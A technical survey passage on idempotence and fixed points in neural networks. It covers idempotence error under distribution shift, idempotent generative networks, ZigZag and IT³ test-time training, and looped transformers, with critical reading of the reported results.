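Mancoridis and Hitzig provide evidence from newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In their tests, a model produces something that should meet a criterion and then judges whether it does. For example, it rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the rewritten question. The tests covered ten models and 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule and myocardial infarction. They then compared how often each model agreed with itself with how often it reproduced medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed.

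The more self-consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for benchmark performance. This doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes, because the study included only ten models and no experiment that changed a model's consistency. Judging an output against a criterion is also different from answering the question again. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models that agree with their own output are generally more reliable.

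### What this means for the hypothesis

The bound helps show when each of the three links in the hypothesis would hold. It can be rearranged as d ≥ (1 − L)‖y₀ − y*‖ − ε. So when shifted inputs make the model's answers worse, the idempotence error is certain to rise only if ε stays small enough. Durasov and colleagues found a correlation of −0.94 between idempotence error and accuracy on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions. Each data point was a batch of images, and corruption levels varied between batches. The correlation could therefore arise because heavier corruption lowers accuracy and raises the idempotence error, even if the error doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones among equally corrupted images.

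A model can lower its idempotence error by copying its drafts, so a lower error is the easiest link to establish and the weakest evidence for the hypothesis. Copying also raises L, which weakens the guarantee. If an update lowers d from 0.1 to 0.05 but raises L from 0.5 to 0.9, the bound with ε = 0 rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

Whether a lower idempotence error means better answers depends mostly on ε. If ε is zero and L stays below 1, an answer with d equal to zero must be right. The constraint is therefore most likely to help when the model doesn't produce the right answer at first but would keep it if given it. This may well be the case for a misspelt question about a fact the model has learned. It probably isn't for a question about an event after the training cut-off, because the model is likely to replace the right answer with an outdated one. A tester can check this before any training by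 taking a labelled sample of shifted questions, giving the model the right answers as drafts, and counting how many it keeps. The tester also needs to include wrong drafts, to detect a model that copies whatever it is given.

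## Enforcing the constraint in training and at test time

A network's idempotence error can fall because its first output has improved, or because the network has learned to return a bad output unchanged. The algorithms below differ mainly in how they encourage the former and prevent the latter. They come from work on image generators, image classifiers and networks that predict a quantity, all of which output numbers rather than text.

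### Minimising the error directly

The simplest algorithm uses the squared idempotence error, ‖f(f(x)) − f(x)‖², as a loss and reduces it by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting every weight slightly to lower the loss.

For example, a network with a single weight, f(x) = wx, outputs w²x when applied twice, so the loss is (w² − w)²x². This is zero if w = 0, when the network outputs only zeros, and if w = 1, when it copies its input. Gradient descent ends at 0 from a starting weight of 0.4, and at 1 from a starting weight of 0.6. The starting weight determines the outcome because the loss contains no information about the task.

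In larger networks, both applications use the same weights, so plain gradient descent lowers the error by changing the first output and, at the same time, training the network to return that output unchanged.

Jensen and Vicary also point out that gradient descent on this loss brings relatively poor improvements even in tiny networks, and that in deep networks the number of terms in the gradient grows exponentially with the number of layers unless the program stores and reuses intermediate results.

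### Rounding a matrix towards idempotence

Their alternative starts from matrices. Suppose that K = P + D, where P is exactly idempotent and D is so small that any product containing it twice is negligible. Jensen and Vicary looked for a combination of powers of K that would be idempotent. With powers up to K³, there is only one:

K′ = 3K² − 2K³.

The effect is easiest to see on the eigenvalues, which are all 0 or 1 in an idempotent matrix. The formula turns an eigenvalue λ into 3λ² − 2λ³. An eigenvalue of 0.9 becomes 0.972 and then 0.998, while 0.4 becomes 0.352, then 0.284, and eventually 0. Repeating the formula rounds every eigenvalue between 0 and 1 to the nearer of the two, except for an eigenvalue of exactly 0.5, which stays the same unless a disturbance, however small, moves it away.

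Rounding preserves a direction that starts with an eigenvalue of 0.6, whether it carries the meaning of a sentence or only its typos, so another loss has to determine what the network should keep.

To extend the idea to any network, Jensen and Vicary compute the first output y = f(x), then a target y′ = 3f(y) − 2f(f(y)). They backpropagate y′ − y, the desired change in the output, in place of the gradient of the loss. Their code backpropagates it only through the first application of f, so the update does not directly train f to return y unchanged when applied again.

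In the one-weight network, the new method's desired change in the weight is 3w² − 2w³ − w, which equals −w(w − 1)(2w − 1). The old method, gradient descent on the direct loss, moves the weight in the same direction. The same is true on average for any symmetric matrix if the inputs are independent standard normal numbers. Any advantage of the new method must therefore come from asymmetric weights and from the non-linear steps between layers. Jensen and Vicary describe its exact relationship to the ordinary gradient as unclear.

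They compared the methods on four networks with between 30 and about 8 million weights, each trained for 2,500 passes on random numbers. The new method had a clearly lower idempotence error on the three larger networks, and on the widest its error was less than a tenth as large. The running times were about the same. The averages exclude runs in which the error never fell below its initial value, so they don't show how often training fails.

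The experiment tests only the second link in the hypothesis, that training can lower the idempotence error, and only for inputs like those in training. It can't show whether a lower error makes right answers more frequent, because these networks processed random numbers and had no task with right answers.

### The three losses of the idempotent generative network

The idempotent generative network (IGN) of Shocher and colleagues does have a task, which is to turn noise into realistic images. Each training step uses real images x, random noise z, and a frozen copy F of the network. F has the same weights as f at the start of the step, but the step changes only f. If D is a distance between images, the three losses are:

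- Reconstruction, D(f(x), x), which trains the network to return real images unchanged.
- Idempotence, D(F(f(z)), f(z)), which moves the first output towards an image that the network already leaves unchanged. Because F is frozen, the network can't reduce this loss by learning to accept a bad output.
- Tightness, −D(f(F(z)), F(z)), which trains the network to change its own generated images when they come back as input.

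Without the tightness loss, the identity function would perfectly satisfy the reconstruction and idempotence losses. With it, tightness and reconstruction conflict on some images, and the outcome depends on how common those images are. If the generator produces a certain kind of face more often than it occurs among the real photographs, tightness outweighs reconstruction, faces of that kind stop being fixed points, and the idempotence loss moves the generator's output elsewhere. If that kind of face is more common among the real photographs, reconstruction outweighs tightness and those faces remain fixed points.

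Shocher and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, this process makes generated images follow exactly the same distribution as real ones. The ideal network would leave some images unchanged and change others by the largest possible amount, with a sudden jump between the two, so no continuous network can match it. They give the tightness loss an eighth of the weight of the other losses for faces and a tenth for handwritten digits. For stability, they also cap the tightness loss at a multiple of the current reconstruction loss.

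The reconstruction loss is what connects fixed points with reality, as training a model to keep right drafts does in question answering.

Shocher and colleagues also tested their network under a form of distribution shift. They trained it on ordinary photographs of faces and on noise, then gave it noisy photographs, greyscale photographs and sketches. It produced natural-looking colour images that kept the structure of the originals. They show these results as pictures and don't score how well the outputs match the original faces. Applying the network a second time often removed remaining flaws, so it was not fully idempotent, since a second application of an idempotent network changes nothing.

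Jensen and Vicary repeated the experiment with their own update for the idempotence and tightness losses. Their digits were comparable to those of Shocher and colleagues, but their faces were worse. With either method, the results depended heavily on the weights given to the three losses. (Their abstract mentions only a reconstruction loss alongside the new method, but the objective in the paper includes tightness too.)

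### Training that diverges or collapses

Two papers from 2025 attribute the difficulty of training IGNs to the tightness loss. Zaman, Liu and Chiu (2025), in *Score-based Idempotent Distillation of Diffusion Models*, point out that the original loss has no lower limit, so the network can always reduce it by moving its second output further away, which can produce enormous changes to the weights. The cap helps less when the reconstruction loss is large, because the cap rises with it.

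Al-Jaff, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *A Non-Adversarial Approach to Idempotent Generative Modelling*, observed the instability on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. An IGN's digits improved at first, then levelled off in quality around 40,000 training steps, after which training diverged. On a simple test with 25 clusters of points in a square grid, the IGN left out the outermost clusters. When they trained it on only 100 photographs of faces, it either collapsed to very few outputs or cycled through a small number of them.

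Both papers replace the tightness loss. Zaman and colleagues guide the idempotent network towards realistic images with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. They measure quality by the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when the generated images as a group are closer to real ones. Their network scored 23.3 on faces, compared with 39 for the original IGN. A model trained for the same time without their new loss scored 123.7. Much of the improvement probably comes from what the diffusion model had already learned about faces.

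Al-Jaff and colleagues instead generate many images for every real one, find the closest, and train the network to move it closer to the real image. They also tested a version of their method without an explicit idempotence loss, which shows what that loss contributes. The figures below are average errors in restoring damaged digits, so lower is better.

| Damage | IGN | New method without idempotence loss | New method with idempotence loss |
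|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Deleted rows and columns | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The idempotence loss made no difference for blur and deleted lines. It helped a little for the two kinds of noise, by 0.03 to 0.05, but results varied by 0.02 to 0.03 between training runs. Most of the improvement over the IGN came from the new way of matching real images. The loss was more useful for generating digits from noise, where it reduced the distance to real digits from 382 to 279 on a measure similar to the Fréchet inception distance.

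This comparison suggests that an explicit idempotence penalty adds little once the network has learned from the training data which outputs are valid. It doesn't show that idempotence itself is useless for restoration. Even without the penalty, the network learned to leave real digits unchanged and to turn everything else into digits, and a network that does both perfectly is idempotent.

Al-Jaff and colleagues also show a failure, in which the new method restored a damaged 9 as a 4 and the IGN restored it as a 3. An idempotent network would return the 4 unchanged, so applying it again would not correct the error.

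### Networks that are idempotent by design

All the losses described so far make a network only approximately idempotent, and mostly on inputs like those in training. According to *Who Said Neural Networks Aren't Linear?* (2025), IGNs are idempotent only near the noise or images they learned from. This is a serious limit for robustness, because shifted inputs may lie outside that region.

The paper's alternative is a network of the form f(x) = g⁻¹(A g(x)), where g is an invertible network and A is a matrix. Applying f twice gives f(f(x)) = g⁻¹(A² g(x)), because g cancels g⁻¹. If A² = A, the network is idempotent on every input, including inputs unlike the training data.

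*Context-dependent manifold learning* (2026) measured the effect of design in autoencoders, networks that compress an input and reconstruct it. Successive outputs differed by about 0.00001 in autoencoders that were idempotent by design. A related network that was only encouraged to meet the same condition still drifted, though less than an unconstrained one.

The study also found that an idempotent autoencoder began to change its own outputs when a second input describing the context was added. The first pass combines the context with the original data, while later passes combine it with a reconstruction, and the design no longer guarantees that both give the same result. A model that receives a question together with a draft answer has a similar structure, so a design that is idempotent for the draft alone may not remain so when the question is added.

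An IGN compares the pixels of its first and second outputs. *Encoder-Decoder Manifold Alignment for Idempotent Generation* (2026) compares their compressed codes instead. The analogous method for text would compare representations of two answers, so that a change of wording need not count as a change of content.

A network that is idempotent everywhere has zero idempotence error even when it is wrong, so the error doesn't help detect unfamiliar inputs and can't be reduced further at test time. The next two methods need a network that is nearly idempotent on its training data but not elsewhere.

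### ZigZag: reading the gap as uncertainty

ZigZag, which Durasov, Dorndorf, Le and Fua published in 2024, uses the idempotence error only as a measurement. The network has the two-input form f(x, y), in which the second input is either an answer or the neutral signal 0. As Durasov and colleagues describe it in their later work, training minimises

‖f(x, y) − y‖ + ‖f(x, 0) − y‖,

where y is the right answer.

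At test time, ZigZag measures uncertainty by the distance between the first and second answers. If a network predicts 55 and then 56 for a wing's lift-to-drag ratio, the prediction is probably close, but if it predicts 70 and then 48, someone should check it. Common alternatives compare the outputs of several networks, or of many random variations of one network, and usually need more passes through a network.

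The training loss contains only right answers and the neutral signal, so it doesn't guarantee that wrong answers cause large gaps. Durasov and colleagues measured these gaps, or idempotence errors, for a network that predicts a wing's lift-to-drag ratio from its outline. The errors were significantly larger for unusually efficient wings, which were left out of the training data, than for ordinary test wings. The first link of the hypothesis, that shifted inputs raise the idempotence error, therefore held in that setting.

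### IT³: reducing the gap before answering

Sun and colleagues introduced the modern form of test-time training in 2020. Their network learns to classify pictures and also learns a second task that needs no human labels, such as predicting how far a picture has been rotated. When a new picture arrives, the method rotates it, updates the network on the second task, and then classifies the picture with the updated network. If the two tasks rely on the same features, training on one can improve the other. But it is hard to invent a suitable second task for data such as wing outlines or tables of house prices.

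IT³, the method of Durasov and colleagues, uses the idempotence error as the second task. It works as follows:

1. Train f with the ZigZag loss and save a frozen copy, F.
2. For a new input x, or a small batch of inputs, compute the first answer f(x, 0).
3. Give this answer to the frozen copy, which returns F(x, f(x, 0)).
4. Change the weights of f to reduce the loss ‖F(x, f(x, 0)) − f(x, 0)‖. One to three such steps are typically enough.
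5. Use the updated network's answer, then restore its original weights before the next input or batch.

The frozen copy has the same purpose as in an IGN. Suppose that for some input, F turns a draft y into 0.5y + 20 and the first answer is 30, so the second is 35. Since F can't change, the gap of 20 − 0.5y closes only at y = 40, and the updates move the first answer towards 40. If the second application could change too, the network could close the gap by learning to return 30 when it receives 30, which would make a possibly wrong answer a fixed point.

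Even with the copy frozen, 40 may be the wrong answer, and if 30 was correct, the updates make the prediction worse. The method also has no effect if F copies its draft or ignores it, because the loss then starts at zero.

Durasov and colleagues propose an online version for data that changes gradually. It never restores the original weights, so what the network learns from one input carries over to the next. The frozen copy would slowly become irrelevant, so they replace it with a moving average of the network's recent weights. This average changes more slowly than the network, which keeps the second answer from simply following the first. They accept that the network may get worse on its original data, because they want it to do well on current inputs.

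### How much IT³ improved the answers

For three tasks, Durasov and colleagues report figures for both versions:

| Task | No updates | IT³ with largest batch | Online IT³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding roads in aerial photographs (quality, higher is better) | 39.5 | 48.7 | 69.8 |
| Predicting a wing's lift-to-drag ratio (error, lower is better) | 38.2 | 37.4 | 34.1 |
| Predicting a car's drag (error, lower is better) | 0.501 | 0.412 | 0.385 |

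The road-detection network was trained on cities in six countries and then tested on photographs of Massachusetts, most of them rural. Quality is the overlap between the predicted and true roads, with a tolerance of five pixels. The offline gain came mostly from finding roads that the network had previously missed. The share of true roads it found rose from 44.3% to 52.7%, while the share of its predictions that were correct rose only from 55.7% to 57.3%.

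For wings, the offline gain was about 2%. The table gives no spread over repeated training runs, so a difference this small could be noise. Even after the updates, the average error was 37.4, which is large given that the ratios in the training data ranged from 0 to 60. Durasov and colleagues used the wings with the highest ratios as the shifted set. The network therefore had to predict values larger than any in its training data, and the frozen copy may well be biased toward answers within the old range. For cars, the offline version reduced the error by 18%.

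Larger batches generally helped. For cars, the error fell from 0.446 with one input at a time to 0.412 with four. Durasov and colleagues acknowledge that the method can be hard to apply to a single input that contains little information. A batch gives the network several examples of the shift at once, but a person asking one question provides only one.

The largest test used ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to images at five levels of severity. With ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, IT³ was more accurate than the unadapted network and four other adaptation methods at every severity level and batch size. These results appear only in a chart, without exact figures. IT³ also did better than other methods on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and at predicting house prices with some of the input data missing. A network trained to predict age from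 photographs of people aged 20 to 60 was more accurate on younger and older people with IT³ than without it.

The updates make answers slower. IT³ took four times as long as the unadapted network for wings, five times for cars and six times for roads. ActMAD, a method that adjusts a network's internal activations to resemble those on training data, took 3 to 4.5 times as long. On ImageNet-C, IT³ used 7.4 GB of memory, compared with 4.5 GB for the unadapted network.

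### Correlation and severity

The correlation of −0.94 between idempotence error and accuracy on ImageNet-C covers batches with different levels of corruption, so severity alone could produce it. Suppose, for example, that accuracy averages 60%, 50%, 40%, 30% and 20% at the five levels of corruption, and that idempotence error averages 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Within each level, let the two vary independently between batches, with standard deviations of 3.5 percentage points and 0.35. The correlation over all batches is then −0.94, although idempotence error doesn't help predict accuracy once the level is known.

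The real data may also contain a relationship within levels. Durasov and colleagues coloured the points by level, so they could compute a separate correlation for each level. Those correlations would still compare whole batches rather than right and wrong answers to individual photographs.

When Durasov and colleagues lowered the idempotence error at test time, the answers usually improved, which is better evidence than a correlation alone. However, any kind of adaptation to the shifted inputs might have produced some of the improvement. They also compared IT³ with other methods that adapt to the test data. One of these, TENT, makes a network's predictions on a batch more confident by adjusting the layers that standardise its activations. IT³ beat TENT on ImageNet-C, so adapting to the batch probably doesn't explain the whole gain. This assumes that all the methods started from equally good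 networks, but the ZigZag loss changes the original training and could have made the network more robust before any test-time update.

### What the online results measure

The online results look much stronger than the offline ones, especially for roads, where the gain over the unadapted network rises from about 9 points to 30. But the online network also trains on far more of the new data. It has been updated on hundreds of photographs of Massachusetts by the end of the stream, whereas the offline network is reset after each batch of at most 16.

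Durasov and colleagues distinguish test-time training, which treats each input separately, from test-time adaptation, which uses many inputs from the same shift. By that definition, the online version is test-time adaptation, and a fair test would compare it with another adaptation method run on the same stream. The table compares it only with the unadapted network and offline IT³, so we can't tell from it how much of the additional gain comes from idempotence and how much from continued exposure to the shifted inputs.

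The order of the stream also helped. For roads, Durasov and colleagues began with the photographs on which the original network made the smallest errors and gradually moved to the hardest. They sorted wings and cars by their aerodynamic properties, from ordinary to extreme. Both orderings depend on the right answers, which nobody has in actual use. The experiment represents inputs that change gradually, but a chatbot may receive a legal question, a misspelt recipe and a request for code within the same minute. Running the same data in random order would show how much of the gain depends on the ordering.

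Two details make the road figures harder to interpret. The table has one baseline for both experiments, although the offline one uses 450 photographs and the online one 890. Durasov and colleagues also write of the offline experiment that they "further train the network on these OOD subsets using the ZigZag method". ZigZag training requires correct answers. If they used the true road maps for the shifted photographs, the offline gain wouldn't measure adaptation to unlabelled data. They describe the online experiment more clearly. Its baseline is the original network without further tuning.

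### From images and wings to language

None of these experiments uses a language model. Shocher, Al-Jaff, Zaman and their colleagues generated images or points in a plane, Jensen and Vicary used random numbers and images, and Durasov and colleagues worked with images, shapes and tables. IT³ provides evidence for all three links of the hypothesis, but only in networks that were trained from the start to take the correct answer as a second input.

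Two differences could prevent the results from carrying over to text. In IT³, the gradient passes from the second answer back through the first because both are continuous numbers. A language model's answer is a sequence of discrete tokens, and the gradient can't pass through the choice of a token without some approximation. A language model's usual training also doesn't include the ZigZag loss. The model may abandon a right draft or keep a wrong one even on familiar questions, and a frozen copy would then be an unreliable guide even before any distribution shift.

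## Repeating layers until the hidden state settles

Developers already use a method related to idempotence in language models. They repeatedly apply some of a model's layers to its hidden state, the intermediate numbers it computes, ideally until those numbers stop changing. This differs from feeding the model's answer back in as input. Researchers have tested the method under distribution shift, but mostly on longer or harder problems, not on unfamiliar wording or subjects.

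### What the loop repeats

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, passes text through a stack of layers. Between layers the text exists as a hidden state, which holds a list of numbers for each token. An ordinary transformer runs each layer once, and each layer has its own weights. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers again and again:

z ← F(z; x)

Here x is the input and z is the hidden state. After the last loop, the model turns z into probabilities for the next token. An equilibrium model is a network that searches for a fixed point, a state z* where F(z*; x) = z*, by looping or by using an equation solver.

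Suppose z and x are single numbers and F(z; x) = 0.5z + x. If x is 3 and z starts at 0, the loop gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, approaching 6. If z starts at 100, the loop gives 53, then 29.5, and also approaches 6. For any x, the fixed point is 2x. Most looped models supply x again at every iteration, which researchers call input injection or recall. Without it, the rule here would be z ← 0.5z, and the loop would approach 0 whatever the value of x.

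Once the hidden state z reaches its fixed point, another loop doesn't change it. This resembles idempotence of the map g(x, ·), which takes a question and a draft answer, except that the draft here is a hidden state and all the looping happens before the model picks its next token. Feeding the finished answer back in as text changes x, so the loop may settle at a different fixed point. A model can therefore reach a fixed point on every token and still rewrite its own paragraph each time someone feeds that paragraph back in.

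### Path independence

*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle et al., 2022) defines a model as path-independent if, for a given input, the loop ends in the same behaviour wherever the hidden state starts. For example, the rule z ← 0.5z + x is path-independent, but z ← z + 1 isn't, because its result depends on the starting value and the number of loops.

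They hypothesize that among models that fit their training data, the path-independent ones make better use of extra loops. Harder problems often need more loops, and a path-independent model can run them without drifting from its answer.

They tested this mainly on prefix sums and mazes. In prefix sums, the network reads a string of 0s and 1s and outputs, at each position, whether the number of 1s so far is odd. They trained it on 32-bit strings and tested it on strings of other lengths. In the maze task, they trained the network to find the way through 9 × 9 mazes and tested it on larger ones.

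To measure path independence, they run the loop on two inputs, A and B, from the usual starting state. They then run it again on each input, starting from the other's final state. The score is the average cosine similarity between each input's two final states, so it is 1 if the two states always point in the same direction.

On 13 × 13 mazes, a network with a score of 1.00 had an accuracy of 100%, and one with a score of 0.32 had 87%. The researchers then searched for starting states that would lower accuracy as much as possible. With the states they found, the first network's accuracy stayed at 100%, while the second's fell to 0%.

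Path independence and accuracy were strongly correlated across networks, but better training could have produced both. So Anil and colleagues retrained 12 prefix-sum networks with changes meant to raise or lower path independence. Starting half the training examples from random noise raised both path independence and accuracy, as did varying the number of loops. Penalizing the network for reaching similar states from different starts lowered both. This is better evidence than the correlation that path independence improves accuracy, although each change may also affect accuracy in other ways. For instance, the penalty distorts the states the network reads its answers from.

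A network can be accurate even if its hidden state never settles. In one maze network, the hidden state ended in a repeating cycle, yet accuracy was 99.98%. A constraint that penalises every remaining change in the hidden state could therefore be stricter than necessary.

Swapping the starting state, like planting a wrong draft, exposes a model that just copies what it receives. A model that gives the same answer to every input would still pass this test, so the hypothesis covers only models that fit their training data.

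### Settling on something useful

Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, sets out three conditions for a loop that can run indefinitely without spoiling its answer:

- Local attraction means that a small disturbance near the fixed point shrinks with further loops. In the example above, it halves each time. In a network, the matrix that describes how one loop changes small disturbances must have no eigenvalue of size 1 or more.
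- Input dependence means that different inputs lead to meaningfully different fixed points.
- Favourable geometry means that the weights meeting the first two conditions fill a broad region, so that training can find them without perfectly chosen settings.

Labovich proves that if a network receives x only at the start, its fixed points are almost always isolated points that the weights determine in advance, so the input can only select one of them. Supplying x in every loop lets the fixed point move smoothly with the input. Outer normalisation, which rescales the hidden state at the end of each loop, makes it easier for a fixed point to attract nearby hidden states.

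He trained one-layer looped transformers with up to 30 loops and tested them with 500. For prefix sums, he trained on 32-bit inputs and tested on 512-bit inputs. For sudoku, he trained on the easier 80% of puzzles and tested on the rest, measuring difficulty by how often a solver had to backtrack. For chess, he trained on puzzles rated below 1600 and tested on puzzles rated from 1600 to 2000. The table gives the percentage of hard problems that the best configuration of each kind solved, averaged over ten training runs.

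| Task | Looped, input in every loop | Looped, input only at the start | Ordinary, 15 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix sums | 99.9 | 0.0 | not compared |
| Sudoku | 34.7 | 8.5 | 0.2 |
| Chess | 41.3 | 17.2 | 40.5 |

Input injection clearly matters, but it is less clear whether looping itself makes a model more robust. The best looped and ordinary models both scored about 78% on easy chess puzzles and about 37 points lower on hard ones, so their robustness gaps were practically equal, although the ordinary models had roughly ten times as many weights. On sudoku, no ordinary model solved more than 4% of even the easy puzzles. Looping helped the network learn sudoku in the first place, so that comparison is weak evidence about how models cope with a shift.

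The results also depended heavily on the training settings. At a higher learning rate, the architecture that had solved 99.9% of long prefix sums averaged 28.9%, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points. A spread that large means some runs solved nearly all the sums and others almost none.

Labovich also checked how often the hidden states of sudoku models settled, using five puzzles for each model. One model settled on four of the five puzzles but solved none of the hard test puzzles. Another settled on only two but solved 37.1% of the hard test puzzles. Five puzzles are too few to estimate a rate reliably, but the first model's results show that a hidden state can settle regularly without leading to right answers. Labovich therefore treats his conditions as necessary but not sufficient.

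### Language models that settle, and one that drifts

These networks are tiny and solve puzzles. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines four looped models that write text: Huginn, Ouro, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to use loops. The researchers ran each model for 128 loops on 256 GSM8K arithmetic questions and, after each loop, measured how far the hidden state was from its final value.

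The hidden states of Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama settled quickly, but Ouro's kept drifting. In the first three models, each layer in the block reached its own fixed point, so the hidden state then followed the same path through the layers on every loop.

Ouro is the only one of the four without input injection, but that may not be the whole explanation. In randomly initialised networks, Ouro's arrangement of normalisation steps was unstable even with input injection.

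The difference matters when a model runs for more loops than it did in training. Blayney and colleagues cite earlier results in which extra loops made Ouro worse, while Huginn stayed the same or improved. The two models differ in many other ways, so Blayney and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with a small version of Parcae. They replaced the part that carries the hidden state from one loop to the next with a single number, ρ, and trained versions with different values. If nothing else in the loop matters, a disturbance shrinks to about a thousandth of its size in five loops when ρ is 0.25, and doesn't shrink at all when ρ is 1.

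All versions trained with an average of 8 loops and at most 16. Beyond 16 loops, perplexity stayed steady for the version with ρ = 0.25 but rose for the version with ρ = 1. This is good evidence that stability lets a language model run for more loops than it did in training. But the test changed the number of loops, not the text the model had to process. The researchers leave open whether settling helps or restricts reasoning.

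### Longer sums and lucky training runs

In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) trained models to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on longer numbers, of 20 to 60 digits. They did 32 training runs for each looped setting and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

Ordinary transformers with 3 or 60 layers did well on short numbers but failed on slightly longer ones. Some looped runs stayed accurate on much longer numbers, while others that did just as well in training collapsed. The standard deviation of accuracy on long numbers, across training runs, was 0.087 for models that always used 20 loops and 0.122 for models that used one loop per digit. (The paper's summary table gives 7.4 and 9.9 percentage points for the same two settings.) It was below 0.01 for the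 ordinary transformers, but this is not much of an advantage because they all failed on long numbers.

Those figures use the best number of loops for each sum, which the researchers chose using the correct answers. Nobody knows that number in actual use, so Kuo and colleagues tried training with a random number of loops within 5 of the problem's length. They also tried RL-Halting, which teaches the model when to stop by rewarding low error. The table gives accuracy on problems of length 20 to 60 when each model follows its own stopping rule.

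| Task | Always 20 loops (%) | One loop per symbol (%) | Random, within 5 (%) | RL-Halting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 17.8 | 14.3 | 29.6 | 39.2 |
| Nested brackets | 51.8 | 34.2 | 85.4 | 93.2 |
| Listing unique symbols | 24.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 77.5 |
| Copying a sequence | 33.0 | 43.8 | 54.4 | 41.3 |

Random variation improved accuracy on every task. On binary addition, it also lowered the flip rate, the share of problems whose answer changes from one loop to the next. The flip rate is this work's closest measure of idempotence error, because it tracks changes in the output rather than in the hidden state.

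Copying is the exception to RL-Halting's success. Compared with one loop per symbol, RL-Halting reduced the standard deviation between runs from 13.2 points to 2.7, but it also lowered accuracy with the best number of loops from 68.7% to 43.2%. Training consistently produced a computation that worked less well on long sequences. Kuo and colleagues point out that a method can achieve stability without achieving extrapolation.

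### Stopping when nothing changes

In *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026) present FPRM, a model that stops looping when its hidden state z is close to a fixed point. After each loop, FPRM compares z with F(z; x), and it stops and answers if the largest difference, relative to the size of F(z; x), is below a threshold. It can therefore use more loops on harder problems without a separate network to decide when to stop.

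A cycle would keep this rule from ever taking effect. For example, z ← 2 − z sends 0 to 2 and 2 back to 0. The remedy is damping, which moves z only part of the way:

z ← ηF(z; x) + (1 − η)z

With η = 0.5, the example goes straight from 0 to 1 and stays there. Damping keeps the same fixed points, since the update leaves z unchanged for any η when F(z; x) = z. FPRM lowers η whenever the difference stops shrinking. It also stops iterating if η becomes too small, so stopping doesn't always mean that the model has found a fixed point.

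In the clearest test of distribution shift, the model must follow a series of shuffles of five objects and report the resulting order. Models were trained on series of 32 shuffles and tested on series of 128. FPRM's accuracy was 98.1% on a version that allows only half of the possible shuffles and 98.8% on one that allows all. TRM, a looped model of similar size, got 45.8% and 39.4%.

Most of that difference doesn't come from the stopping rule. When Movahedi and colleagues gave TRM an extra layer that combines neighbouring positions, which suits this task, it reached 91.4% on the first version and 97.2% on the second with a fixed amount of computation. With its own learned stopping rule, the improved TRM fell to 65.3% on the first version but still reached 96.2% on the second. Stopping when the hidden state settles was a more reliable way to save computation than TRM's learned rule, but at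 most a modest improvement over running the loop for long enough.

FPRM also solved 94.2% of Sudoku-Extreme, a set of hard puzzles, compared with a reported 74.7% for TRM. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 6.2%, below TRM's reported 7.8%. The researchers tested only algorithmic tasks like these and describe transfer to other domains as an open challenge.

### Whether looped models should learn fixed points

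Developers of looped language models disagree about whether to make the hidden state settle at a fixed point. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi et al., 2026) describes two camps. One, which includes the developers of Ouro, uses a small, fixed number of loops and doesn't try to make the hidden state settle. The other, which includes the developers of Huginn, trains the hidden state to settle and runs many more loops.

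Huang and colleagues also favor fixed points, mainly because they save computation and memory. As a transformer generates text, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token, and a looped model normally stores a separate set for each loop. If the hidden state has settled, the set from the last loop can replace the others. Doing this barely changed Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K but sharply lowered Ouro's. In their own 1.6-billion-parameter model, trained with a fixed number of loops, accuracy fell from 50.6% to 21.2%.

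The case for the first camp is that a model trained at a single number of loops predicts best at that number. Varying the number encourages fixed points but leaves less training for the number that users will run. Huang and colleagues let the model learn how to divide its training between different numbers of loops. At 1.6 billion parameters, the result matched the average benchmark score of fixed-loop training while storing a third as many keys and values. This suggests that encouraging fixed points need not lower average benchmark scores at this size, but it isn't evidence that fixed points make a model more accurate on unfamiliar inputs.

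It is also hard to tell how much either kind of looping improves a language model. Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop* that the main published results for Ouro and Huginn compare them with dense models (ordinary ones without loops) trained on different data, so any advantage could come from the data.

They therefore trained looped and dense models on the same 310 billion tokens. The looped model has 1.4 billion parameters and uses four loops.

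| Benchmark | Dense, 1.4 billion (%) | Looped, 1.4 billion (%) | Dense, 3.9 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 69.1 | 83.3 | 82.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 54.1 | 63.8 | 64.5 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 46.5 | 56.8 | 58.2 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.3 | 59.3 | 67.9 |

The looped model easily beat the dense model of its own size, but training it took about four times as much computation. The larger dense model is a fairer comparison, since it needs as much computation to answer as the looped model does with three loops. It did about as well in arithmetic and better on HellaSwag, and the looped model took 1.4 times as much computation to train. Marchenko and colleagues add that most other recent work finds looped models behind dense ones when both use the same amount of computation. Looping seems to be a good way to get more from a limited number of weights,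 particularly for reasoning. These benchmarks don't compare familiar with shifted inputs, so they don't measure the robustness gap.

### Longer problems and reworded ones

None of these experiments tests a change of domain or wording in text. The closest is a side experiment in which Anil and colleagues trained networks to recognise slightly blurred handwritten digits, then tested them on very blurred ones. Like typos, blur lowers the quality of the input.

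Success on longer problems may not carry over to typos. A longer sum needs more steps of a procedure the model has already learned, and extra loops can supply them, but a misspelt question may need no more steps than a clean one. The difficulty is in the input x, and input injection supplies the same misspelling on every loop.

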